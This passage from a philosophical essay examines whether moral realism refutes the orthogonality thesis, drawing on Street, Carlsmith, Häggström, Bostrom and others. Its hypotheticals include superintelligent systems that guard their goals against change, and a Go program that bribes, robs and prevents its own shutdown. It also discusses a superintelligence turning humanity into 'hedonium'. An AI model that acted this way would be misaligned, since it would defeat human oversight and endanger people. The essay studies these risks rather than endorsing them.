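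In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) raises a related problem for ethics by arguing that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to survive, look after their children and return favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill other males' offspring. Street admits that the details of this evolutionary history are speculative.

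The realist has to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could be right only by luck, just as a boat bound for Bermuda could get there only by luck if it drifted with the wind and tides.

Alternatively, the realist could say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. She instead compares the feeling that you ought to help someone who has helped you to the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface. Both help you survive, and the feeling does so because of what it makes you do, whether or not it is true. She thinks this explanation is simpler and clearer than Parfit's, and explains more about why people value the particular things they do.

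Street also considers the reply that people can correct their values by reasoning. She answers that people can assess a value only by relying on other values. If natural selection distorted all their values, they would be using some distorted values to test others.

The same difficulty arises for an AI, with training in place of natural selection. If the training had no connection with moral truth, more careful reflection might only make the system's values more consistent. If the system learned true moral beliefs from human writing, it would have them because people already did, which would not show that intelligence leads to moral truth from any starting point.

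### Rosie and the envelope

A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* cites a 2022 essay by Joe Carlsmith on the ignorance of "normative realism bot". Carlsmith imagines a robot called Rosie whose goal is to follow the instructions in a certain envelope. She wakes up in a computer simulation. Its creator, Ed, tells her that the envelope is on his desk, outside the simulation, and that nobody has ever opened it. He chose her values by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel said helium, so Rosie feels strongly that helium is good.

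Rosie does not know what is in the envelope. Her feelings about helium are not evidence of its contents, because nothing connects Merkel's associations with the instructions. Thinking harder would only make her admiration for helium more consistent.

It would not help if the instructions were necessary truths. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, but if Rosie felt it was 9 only because 9 reminded Merkel of apple pie, she should still give that answer a probability of about one in ten. She could do better by calculating the digit, and realists need to describe a comparable way to discover moral truths.

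Carlsmith allows that a belief can be evidence for a fact that didn't cause it, if something else explains both. Suppose a witch threw a dart at the periodic table, wrote the element it hit in the envelope, and made Merkel associate that element with apple pie. Rosie's feelings would then be excellent evidence about the instructions, because the throw explains both. But Carlsmith is arguing against non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are something over and above the natural world. On this view, no event made it true that pleasure is good, so no event could explain both that fact and our belief in it.

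The philosopher David Enoch proposes another link. He argues that survival is at least somewhat good and that natural selection made people value it, so their values are roughly right. Carlsmith compares this to Rosie announcing that the envelope happens to recommend whatever Merkel associates with apple pie. Enoch admits that some luck remains but considers this acceptable. *Darwin and moral realism* replies to Street that the realist can accept one side of her dilemma if a certain moral claim is true and the other if it is false. This may show that realists can avoid contradiction, but a system could not use it to determine whether the claim is true.

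Another objection is that the problem affects all knowledge. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. Carlsmith replies that once we trust our senses, we can explain in detail how eyes work and why they evolved. But if Rosie trusts her feelings, her only explanation for their accuracy is that she was extraordinarily lucky. He admits he can't say exactly what separates the two cases.

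Carlsmith thinks non-naturalists would do better to claim that minds can somehow detect moral facts. That claim would have consequences we could check. We would expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about ethics, as we expect them to agree about prime numbers, and a very intelligent paperclip maximiser to realise that happiness is better than paperclips. Carlsmith doubts that it would, but Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends on the maximiser realising this.

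### Predicting what people call right

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. This shows that a system can learn how people talk about morality, which is different from learning what is right. A model trained only on the writings of a society that accepted slavery might predict perfectly what its members would say about it, but would repeat their mistake if it had no other source of moral knowledge.

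Two researchers who disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five can still agree about every word in a model's training data, how the training works and what the model will say. Settling their disagreement would not help them predict what it will say unless the moral truth had influenced what people wrote. Arithmetic differs in that people can check the model's answers by counting objects.

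A system could try to predict what people would think after long and careful reflection. This would correct many errors, such as those based on false beliefs about how much pain animals feel. But it would still be a prediction about people, and a realist thinks even their most considered judgements could be wrong.

Predicting our considered judgements might amount to moral knowledge if realism is false. Street describes a view on which someone has a reason to do something if they would judge so after making all their values consistent. On this view, an AI that could predict our considered judgements would know what reasons we have. But its own reasons would depend on its own values, so a perfectly consistent paperclip maximiser might be right to think it had reason to make paperclips.

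### The parallel postulate and pluralism

Some mathematical questions have more than one correct answer. Euclid assumed that if a line crosses two others, and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side. Mathematicians tried for centuries to prove this assumption, called the parallel postulate, from his other assumptions, and eventually found that they could replace it. In hyperbolic geometry, which is consistent if Euclid's geometry is, some such lines never meet, and the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

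A geometer who accepts the parallel postulate and one who rejects it can both be right, because they are describing different kinds of space. Measurements can show which geometry best fits the space we live in, but the other is still valid mathematics.

Clarke-Doane describes mathematical pluralism, which extends this idea to set theory, the theory of collections on which most of mathematics rests. One of its axioms, the axiom of choice, is that every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set. If the other usual axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it. A pluralist says that some universes of sets satisfy the axiom and others do not.

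Pluralism answers Field's challenge by explaining how mathematicians could have true beliefs without being lucky. If they had adopted different axioms, their beliefs would still have been true, because those axioms would have described a different part of mathematics.

Arithmetic may be an exception. Suppose a computer searches for a proof that 0 = 1 from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Most people think there is a definite fact about whether it would ever find one. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane holds that at least some arithmetic is objective in this sense, and that even stating the reliability challenge depends on it.

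This makes the comparison with calculus and simple sums less helpful to moral realists. A system must get ordinary arithmetic right for its plans to work, but it could design a factory without deciding whether the axiom of choice is true of every collection of sets. Basic moral principles seem more like that axiom than like 2 + 2 = 4. If the best explanation of our reliability about such axioms is that there are many correct answers, a similar explanation in ethics would give no reason to expect every intelligent system to arrive at the same morality.

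### When the facts leave open what to do

An ethical pluralist would say there are many properties resembling rightness. Perhaps we *ought-1* to kill one person to save five, but *ought-2* not to. Someone who accepts the first claim and someone who accepts the second can both be correct, like the two geometers.

Pluralism is less satisfying in ethics than in mathematics. Clarke-Doane points out that we can study both geometries, but we can't both kill the one person and not kill them. Knowing that we ought-1 to kill them and ought-2 not to still leaves us wondering whether to do it. *Rationalism and the Moral Benacerraf Problem* argues that only pluralism solves the moral version of Benacerraf's problem, but that it is unsatisfying for this reason.

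Clarke-Doane goes further in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that someone could know an act has some descriptive property, such as producing the most pleasure, and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane argues that someone could also know they ought to do something and still wonder whether to do it. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he calls a rival standard for what to do "ought-twin". Even if we ought to kill the one person, we ought-twin not to. We ought to follow the first standard, but we ought-twin to follow the second.

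One reply is that the real "ought" is special because it picks out a more fundamental feature of the world. Clarke-Doane asks whether being fundamental is a reason to follow the real "ought". If it is not, being fundamental is irrelevant to the choice between standards. If it is, some rival standard will favour being "fundamental-twin", and the same question will arise.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggests that there may be no rival standards, just as there may be nothing that is almost but not quite consciousness. Clarke-Doane responds that we could still ask whether to consult the one standard there is. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but we don't have to check that helping would be good. McGrath also argues that facts can settle some questions, since knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane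 replies that even then we have to decide which rules of reasoning to use.

In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the problem and offers what he considers a better version. He thinks normative pluralism itself faces serious difficulties, and that the challenge is essentially one he had already raised in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts*.

If Clarke-Doane is right, a paperclip maximiser could discover every moral fact and still have to decide whether to protect people or make paperclips. Someone might object that accepting "I ought to protect people" in the ordinary sense already involves taking a practical stance in favour of protecting them. But on that view, a system that only recorded which acts have the property of rightness would not yet have accepted that it ought to do them, and becoming better at discovering facts might not be enough to make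 it take that stance.

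## Whether knowing what is right would change a system's goals

Moral knowledge would stop a system from making paperclips only if it changed what the system wanted. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a six-step argument that it probably would:

1. There are moral facts, as moral realists believe.
2. Greater intelligence tends to give agents more true beliefs.
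3. It therefore tends to give them more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that an act is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. Superintelligent agents will therefore probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

### Combining tendencies

Even if intelligence brings true moral beliefs, the argument also needs these beliefs to constrain final goals. A commenter on the post finds two gaps in this step. First, believing that some objectively correct code forbids an act is different from believing that the act is wrong. A historian of religion, for example, can know what a code forbids without accepting it. Second, someone who believes an act is wrong may do it anyway, just as some people eat meat despite thinking it is wrong.

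Another commenter points out that the argument combines several tendencies and then concludes that superintelligent agents are "likely" to be moral. Tendencies can weaken greatly when combined. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between intelligence and true moral beliefs, between true moral beliefs and moral motives, and between moral motives and moral final goals. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is none.) If each factor affects only the next one, and does so linearly, the correlation between intelligence and moral final goals is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Intelligence would then account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in how moral the agents' goals are.

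The overall correlation could even be negative if intelligence also affects goals in some other way. It may well do so, because a more intelligent paperclip maximiser would be better at preventing changes to its goal.

The post argues against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible goals. Its author thinks the argument also works against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, but concedes in a footnote that it does not work against the weak form, which is only the claim that a paperclip maximiser is a possible mind.

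The argument against Armstrong has the same problem. If 99 out of 100 superintelligences were moral and the other made paperclips, the post's conclusion would be true, but so would the claim that a superintelligence could want only paperclips. To refute Armstrong or the strong form, a critic would have to show that moral knowledge changes the goals of every intelligent agent without a defect, not just most of them.

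### Häggström's three conditions

Moral realism alone does not show that knowing what is right would change a system's goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a superintelligent system whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and which has worked out that killing everyone would improve its chances. He asks how it would respond to the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility". The claim might mean that killing everyone would violate more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. The system could easily recognize that either is true, but neither fact would give it a motive to spare anyone, because neither would help it win at Go.

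Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, concludes that objective morality would force the system to change course only if three things were true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns what it is will act on it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He calls the ability to learn moral truth "cognitivism" and the compulsion to act on it "internalism", but philosophers usually mean something weaker by both words. Cognitivism is normally the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Internalism normally requires only that these judgements bring some motivation.

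The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a system that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that a sufficiently intelligent agent can't.

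Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there may also be an intermediate possibility. If agents revise their goals over time, the orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle on almost any goal, whereas the Tall Order suggests that they would all settle on the same one. They might instead settle on one of a limited set of goals. Designers would then have to give a system a starting goal that would lead it towards one of the better ones.

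### Internalism about some minds and about all minds

Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) defines it, leaves open whether a moral judgement is a belief or a state more like a desire. It concerns the motivation that comes with making a moral judgement, and doesn't imply that any particular agent will make one. An internalist can therefore conclude that an agent with no motive to protect people has not sincerely judged that it ought to protect them. A paperclip maximiser could then predict perfectly which acts people would call right without ever making a moral judgement of its own. So ordinary internalism is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

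On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a stronger view, which he calls "universalist moral internalism". It holds that, by definition, knowing what is right motivates any being that knows it. This view does conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because a paperclip maximiser that learned what was right would have to want something besides paperclips. Yudkowsky notes that modern philosophers do not usually mean this by "internalism". Moral judgements generally motivate humans, but that is weak evidence for the stronger view, since other minds could work differently.

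Reasons internalism may even support the orthogonality thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes judgement internalism, which connects motivation with *judging* that one has a reason, from reasons internalism, which connects motivation with *having* a reason. Suppose an agent has a reason to protect people only if doing so would serve something it already wants. Then a paperclip maximiser has no reason to protect people except when they are useful for making paperclips, so it isn't overlooking a reason that a more intelligent agent would notice.

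### Which views are consistent

The following four claims can't all be true, assuming that morality forbids turning people into paperclips:

- There are moral truths that hold for every agent.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
- Any agent that learned them would act on them.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

The table shows what a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would be like if one of these claims were false.

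| Claim rejected | Resulting view | The paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths hold for every agent | Noncognitivism: moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, not beliefs | Does not approve of protecting people, and so does not judge it right |
| Moral truths hold for every agent | Relativism: moral truths depend on a standpoint | May be right, from its own standpoint, that it ought to make paperclips |
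| Moral truths hold for every agent | Nihilism: nothing is right or wrong | Sees that nothing is right, so no moral belief moves it |
| Intelligent agents would learn them | Moral truth is hidden from some intelligent minds | Never learns that it is doing wrong |
| Agents that learned them would act on them | Externalism, or an internalism on which other motives can win | Knows that it is doing wrong and carries on |
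| Any intelligence can go with any goal | The orthogonality thesis is false | Cannot exist |

Someone could therefore accept both the orthogonality thesis and the view that moral knowledge always leads to action. But if they also think that intelligent agents would learn any moral truths there are, they have to accept noncognitivism, relativism or nihilism.

Yudkowsky considers someone who thinks that a true moral argument must be compelling to everyone, sees that none is compelling to a paperclip maximiser, and becomes a nihilist, concluding that no moral argument is true. He calls this reasoning self-undermining, because the paperclip maximiser does not care whether its own standard is compelling to everyone. Only someone with roughly human concerns would give up a standard because it was not compelling to everyone.

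If the maximiser could predict everything people think and say about morality, denying that it "truly understands" what is right would not make it less dangerous.

Philosophers face a related puzzle about human beings. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and they seem to necessarily motivate people, but according to Hume, beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate people, while others reject Hume's theory. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs.

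*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis* tries to estimate support for the thesis from a survey of professional philosophers. It counts philosophers as rejecting the thesis if they accepted realism, cognitivism and internalism, counts the rest as accepting it, and leaves out anyone who answered "Other" to any of the three questions. By this method, 66 per cent accept the thesis.

Commenters replied that moral truth might exist even if some intelligent agents could not discover it, and that many philosophers were probably thinking only of humans when they answered the question about internalism. These objections suggest that the 66 per cent estimate is too low. Another commenter thought it was too high, because some people who are not moral realists also reject the thesis. The author agreed that the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

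### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom welcomes Hume's theory as support for the orthogonality thesis but does not rely on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
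- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

Bostrom adds that the thesis could still be true even if everyone who fully understood the moral facts had to act on them. An agent might lack some ability that full understanding requires and still be excellent at finding ways to achieve its goals.

*Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, quotes the philosopher John Danaher's assessment of the three replies. He expects a committed realist to reject the appeal to standing desires, because such a realist will think that true moral beliefs overwhelm any other motive. He finds it hard to imagine an AI with nothing like beliefs or desires but allows that one might be possible.

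Danaher thinks the hardest reply to defeat is that intelligence may not bring the relevant beliefs. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is the ability to get what one wants, which may not require true beliefs about everything. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, not truth, and so might favour some false beliefs. Many philosophers dispute Plantinga's argument, and people who build AI systems would presumably want them to have true beliefs. But a system could be right about metals, markets and human behaviour and still have no moral beliefs.

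A commenter on the post argues that the distinction Bostrom draws between his view and Hume's is trivial, because Hume's theory is close enough to the truth if an agent's other desires can always outweigh its motivating beliefs. But for any given goal, it is enough for Bostrom's thesis that one possible highly intelligent agent wants that goal more strongly than its moral beliefs oppose it. Moral beliefs could still be strong motives in other minds.

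In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers to Bostrom's appeal to standing desires. One is that nobody could just install an overriding desire in an AI system, because people train these systems and cannot simply program values into them. This would limit what people can build now, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a desire is impossible.

His other answer is that an agent with a powerful desire for paperclips could still overcome that desire. Once it experienced pleasure, it would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. Humans have overcome some of their evolved instincts, such as disgust at harmless acts, through reflection.

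But when people overcome disgust, they usually rely on other things they care about, such as fairness or the happiness of the people involved. A pure paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips. The human examples show that reflection can settle a conflict between values, but it is not clear that reflection can produce a new value in a mind that has only one.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be a better example for the realist. According to Bentham's Bulldog, if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligence would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He also uses the example to answer the Humean claim that moral facts cannot motivate an agent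 without some earlier desire.

How irrational the man seems depends partly on the details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses an interpretation by Sharon Street, on which the man's preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday begins. He is effectively working against himself, because before Tuesday he makes sure that he will suffer when it comes. On Monday he might pay $50 to have an agonising operation on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, to avoid a slight headache on Wednesday. A minute after midnight, he would regret this and pay far more to undo the arrangement.

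This man does badly even at getting what he wants, because he keeps making sacrifices that frustrate his own desires. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflict, since it values paperclips equally every day of the week.

Now suppose the man hates the agony while it lasts but never regrets having chosen it. His earlier and later preferences no longer conflict, so the remaining complaint is that he draws an arbitrary line between Tuesdays and other days. Many people will still think he is making a mistake. But he already cares about pain on other days, so an argument that Tuesday's pain is no different can appeal to that concern. A paperclip maximiser need not care about pain on any day. The realist has to show that the badness of pain could move a mind that had never cared about pain, which Parfit's example does not do.

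An AI might not be able to feel pleasure or pain. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a system clever enough to destroy the world might have to be conscious, and that even an unconscious one might work out that pleasure is desirable, or try to become conscious to find out. He says that if many aliens told humans that something called "shmeasure" was good, fully rational humans would try to experience it. But most humans already want to find out what is good. A paperclip maximiser would look into shmeasure only if it expected this to lead to more paperclips.

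Even an AI that cared about its own pleasure might not care about anyone else's. Bentham's Bulldog replies, following Parfit, that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, like the distinction between Tuesdays and other days. He admits this is controversial, and some philosophers think it can be rational to care more about oneself.

### Amoralists and psychopaths

Some people seem to know what is right and not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "amoralist" as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent". Externalists use such cases to argue that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it. Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as the externalists' everyday examples.

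*Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes how this dispute usually goes. Internalists describe someone who uses moral language without being moved by it, and expect us to hesitate to say that this person is really making a moral judgement. Externalists reply that we can conceive of someone who makes the judgement and is indifferent to it. An internalist might say that when a psychopath admits that stealing is wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong.

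The internalist's answer does little to refute the orthogonality thesis. If the psychopath has made no moral judgement, he has still become an expert on what people call right and wrong without acquiring any moral motive, and a paperclip maximiser could do the same. The depressed person is different, because she may have cared before she became ill and may care again when she recovers. Her example shows that moral motivation can fail, but not that a mind could lack it from the start.

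Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the objection that some psychopaths are very intelligent. He says that no intelligent people are indifferent to their own suffering, so intelligence might at least make a system care about its own pleasure and pain. He also thinks that seeing why one is rationally required to care about others involves following a complex argument of Parfit's and then doing what one has most reason to do. Most humans are weak-willed, but he says a fully rational AI would not be. He adds that clever people also disagree about some theories of consciousness, which does not show that a superintelligence couldn't find out which theory is true.

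The comparison with theories of consciousness works only if psychopaths do not know that hurting people is wrong, rather than knowing it and being indifferent. The point about suffering is also weak evidence about AI, because all humans inherited the capacity for pain from ancestors whom it helped to survive. Strength of will does not favour morality in particular. An AI without weakness of will would do whatever it judged best, but a paperclip maximiser might judge plans only by how many paperclips they would produce.

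Bentham's Bulldog also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who suggests that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't see education as a way to make people morally better. A commenter replies that education can improve people who already have some moral goals. A child who learns that stealing causes suffering may stop stealing because the child already dislikes suffering, but the same lesson might have no effect on a psychopath.

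### Some motivation and decisive motivation

Even if moral knowledge motivated every intelligent agent, it might not motivate them enough to make them moral. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* offers two defences of the claim that moral beliefs constrain goals. The stronger is that an ideally rational agent has a decisive reason not to adopt a final goal it judges wrong. The weaker is that a sufficiently rational agent would have some motivation not to do what it believes is wrong, although other motives might outweigh it. According to the paper, the weaker claim supports the argument against the thesis but does not guarantee that even perfectly rational agents will be moral.

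Suppose an agent scores each plan by the formula

C − mH,

where C is the number of paperclips the plan produces, H is the number of people it kills, and m is how many paperclips the agent would give up to avoid killing one person. A pure paperclip maximiser has an m of 0. Now suppose that learning the moral facts raises m to 10. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for only a few paperclips, so the agent would no longer kill people for their iron. But if it could make an extra trillion paperclips by destroying a city of a million people, the plan would score

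1,000,000,000,000 − 10 × 1,000,000 = 999,990,000,000,

and the agent would destroy the city. It would spare the city only if m were more than a million. Even then, a plan that promised enough paperclips could outweigh any number of deaths. For the moral motive to be decisive in every case, the agent would have to rule out wrongful killing altogether, however many paperclips it would bring.

If every intelligent agent had even a small moral motive, the orthogonality thesis would be false when taken literally, because no such agent could care only about paperclips. But a small motive would do little to protect people. The strong version, if true, would protect them much better, but it is a claim about reasons. An agent can have a decisive reason not to do something and still do it, unless something in the agent makes it respond to reasons.

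### Multiplying the probabilities

Let R be the claim that moral realism is true, A that a superintelligent system would learn the moral truth, M that this would give it some moral motivation, and D that the motivation would prevail over its other goals. The probability that all four are true is

P(R) × P(A | R) × P(M | R, A) × P(D | R, A, M).

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability. For example, P(A | R) is the probability that the system would learn the moral truth if realism is true.

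The 85 per cent for realism in this table is Bentham's Bulldog's figure, and the other figures are only illustrations.

| Realism | Access | Some motivation | It prevails | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Someone can thus be fairly confident of every step and still think the conclusion is unlikely. If Bentham's Bulldog based his probability of about 50 per cent for the orthogonality thesis only on these four claims, he would have to give the last three an average probability of about 84 per cent.

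The steps are not independent, so multiplying separate probability estimates for each one would be a mistake. A non-naturalist who follows Carlsmith's advice and claims that minds can detect moral facts should give access a high probability. But this form of realism makes more claims than realism in general, so it should start with a lower probability.

The orthogonality thesis could also be false for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the inefficiencies that Christiano suggested, so the product is not quite the probability that the thesis is false. Häggström concludes only that the chance that the Tall Order is true makes a catastrophe less likely, without reducing the risk to zero.

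### The realist's wager

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we should perhaps assume realism even if it is probably false. He thinks that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. We can therefore ignore the possibility that realism is false when we decide what to do. He gives this argument, called the realist's wager, a 50 per cent chance of being good. He calculates a 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 per cent chance that realism is false and the wager fails, and writes that "there's still a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true".

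The multiplication is correct, but 92.5 per cent is the probability that *either* realism is true *or* the wager works. The probability that realism is true is still 85 per cent. A homeowner has a good reason to buy insurance, but buying it does not make a fire more likely. Similarly, the wager is about what is at stake if realism is true, and those stakes do not make realism more likely. Evidence for realism would have to be more likely if realism is true than if it is false.

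The difference matters because an AI system's behaviour would not depend on how humans bet. If there are no moral facts, a paperclip maximiser will not discover any, even if its makers had an excellent reason to act as though there were. The wager therefore should not raise the probability that the orthogonality thesis is false.

Carlsmith also thinks that following the wager leads to bad decisions. He imagines an angel called Martha, who knows whether non-naturalist realism is true. She will give you $100 if it is true, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that realism is true and a 99 per cent chance of nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters. Under the wager, you should ignore the burning, since it would happen only if nothing mattered. The deal is then worth 1 per cent of $100,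 or $1, so you should accept it, but Carlsmith would refuse.

Some people will say that things could matter even if non-naturalist realism is false. Carlsmith agrees, and uses an example to show how much this changes the wager. Suppose you give realism a probability of 10 per cent, nihilism 89 per cent, and the view that things matter in a purely natural world 1 per cent. Martha offers you a red button that saves one life if realism is true and a blue button that saves N lives if it is false. If you ignore nihilism, as the wager does, the red button saves an expected 0.1 × 1 lives and the blue one 0.01 × N. The wager therefore favours the red button if N is less than ten, even though the blue button has a 90 per cent chance of saving someone and the red one only 10 per cent.

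Carlsmith also points out that nihilism implies there are no facts about what we should care about, so it does not imply that we should stop caring whether children burn.

Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* reports that Yudkowsky held a version of the wager in 1997 in connection with superintelligence. The essay compares the wager to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle", which would do infinite good if such a being existed. This reply is effective if moral realism is as incoherent as a square circle, but less so against people who think realism is coherent though unlikely.

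Neglecting an AI's goals because it will discover morality by itself would be like accepting Martha's deal. The AI's makers would save some work if realism and the other conditions hold, but the result could be a disaster if they do not. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this. He thinks his argument is a reason for hope, but that people should do far more research on the risks.

### When moral goals are dangerous

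A system that did what was objectively right might still kill everyone. Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then want to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would turn us into hedonium too.

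Bentham's Bulldog accepts this implication. He says that if killing us is objectively good, we should be killed, and if it is wrong, a moral superintelligence will not do it. He even thinks an AI that cared only about its own pleasure might be better than the way things are now, since it might feel an enormous amount of pleasure.

His answer is consistent, but it means a realist who expects AI to become moral can't infer that humans will survive without also knowing what morality requires. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* points out that if our present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could seem almost arbitrary to us.

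Bostrom suggests that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a superintelligence could compromise by turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leaving the Milky Way for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. But a system that always did what was objectively best would have no reason to spare our galaxy, since turning it into hedonium would produce even more pleasure. Designers could secure the compromise only if they could give a superintelligence a goal other than the morally best one and keep it from abandoning that goal when it learned the moral truth.

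## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

By Bostrom's definition of intelligence, an agent can be extremely intelligent without ever asking whether its final goal is worth pursuing. Some critics think this definition leaves out part of what makes humans intelligent, since people question their goals and sometimes change them. If a superintelligent system could do this too, it might give up a goal such as making paperclips.

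### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, but at a much higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one is given. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow. The argument "A feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" fails in the same way, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

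General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but this does not fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply to only one part of a superintelligent system's abilities. Another part might affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon therefore try to use one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they doubt the second premise. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about this goal and drop it, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system far more capable than humans could not do the same.

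If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they are harmless because they deal only with the board. A program would become dangerous only if it took into account, for example, that it cannot win after someone switches it off. To do this, it would have to widen its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that could widen its frame this far would stop short of considering whether its goal was any good. They find it arbitrary that a Go program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not think that "some things are more important than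 me winning at Go".

The general is a doubtful example of someone judging her own goals. She gives up the battle because this helps her win the war, so she is considering a wider range of means without evaluating the end. She could do this brilliantly in an unjust war without ever asking whether the war was just.

A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with a human player. Suppose you learn that everyone you know is in a secret prison, and that you are in a simulation whose other inhabitants feel nothing. The prisoners will go free if white wins a certain game of Go in the simulation, and will be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe the player with the black stones, rob a simulated bank to get the money and make sure that nobody switched you off. You would consider everything in the simulated world,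 but only as a means to a win for white. Like the humans whom aliens pay for paperclips, you would have a further reason for wanting white to win, so the example shows only that you can plan this way without reflecting on whether Go matters.

Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, the theoretical reward maximiser, as an example of a superintelligent system whose goal stays fixed. The paper's authors replied that AIXI cannot reason about goals at all, so it does not show that an agent could reason about its goals and keep them. Their reply is fair, but in making it they concede that an agent could in theory plan across a vast range of environments without reasoning about its goals. It remains uncertain whether a practical system could.

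In the same discussion, the authors restated their concern as whether a single system could be both out of human control and free to have any goal. This version does not depend on a word with two meanings. However, the argument does not require that the system be free to have any goal, since an uncontrolled system would be a risk if it could have even one goal that led to human extinction.

### Häggström's reply

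Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, fail to reflect on them despite being able to, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

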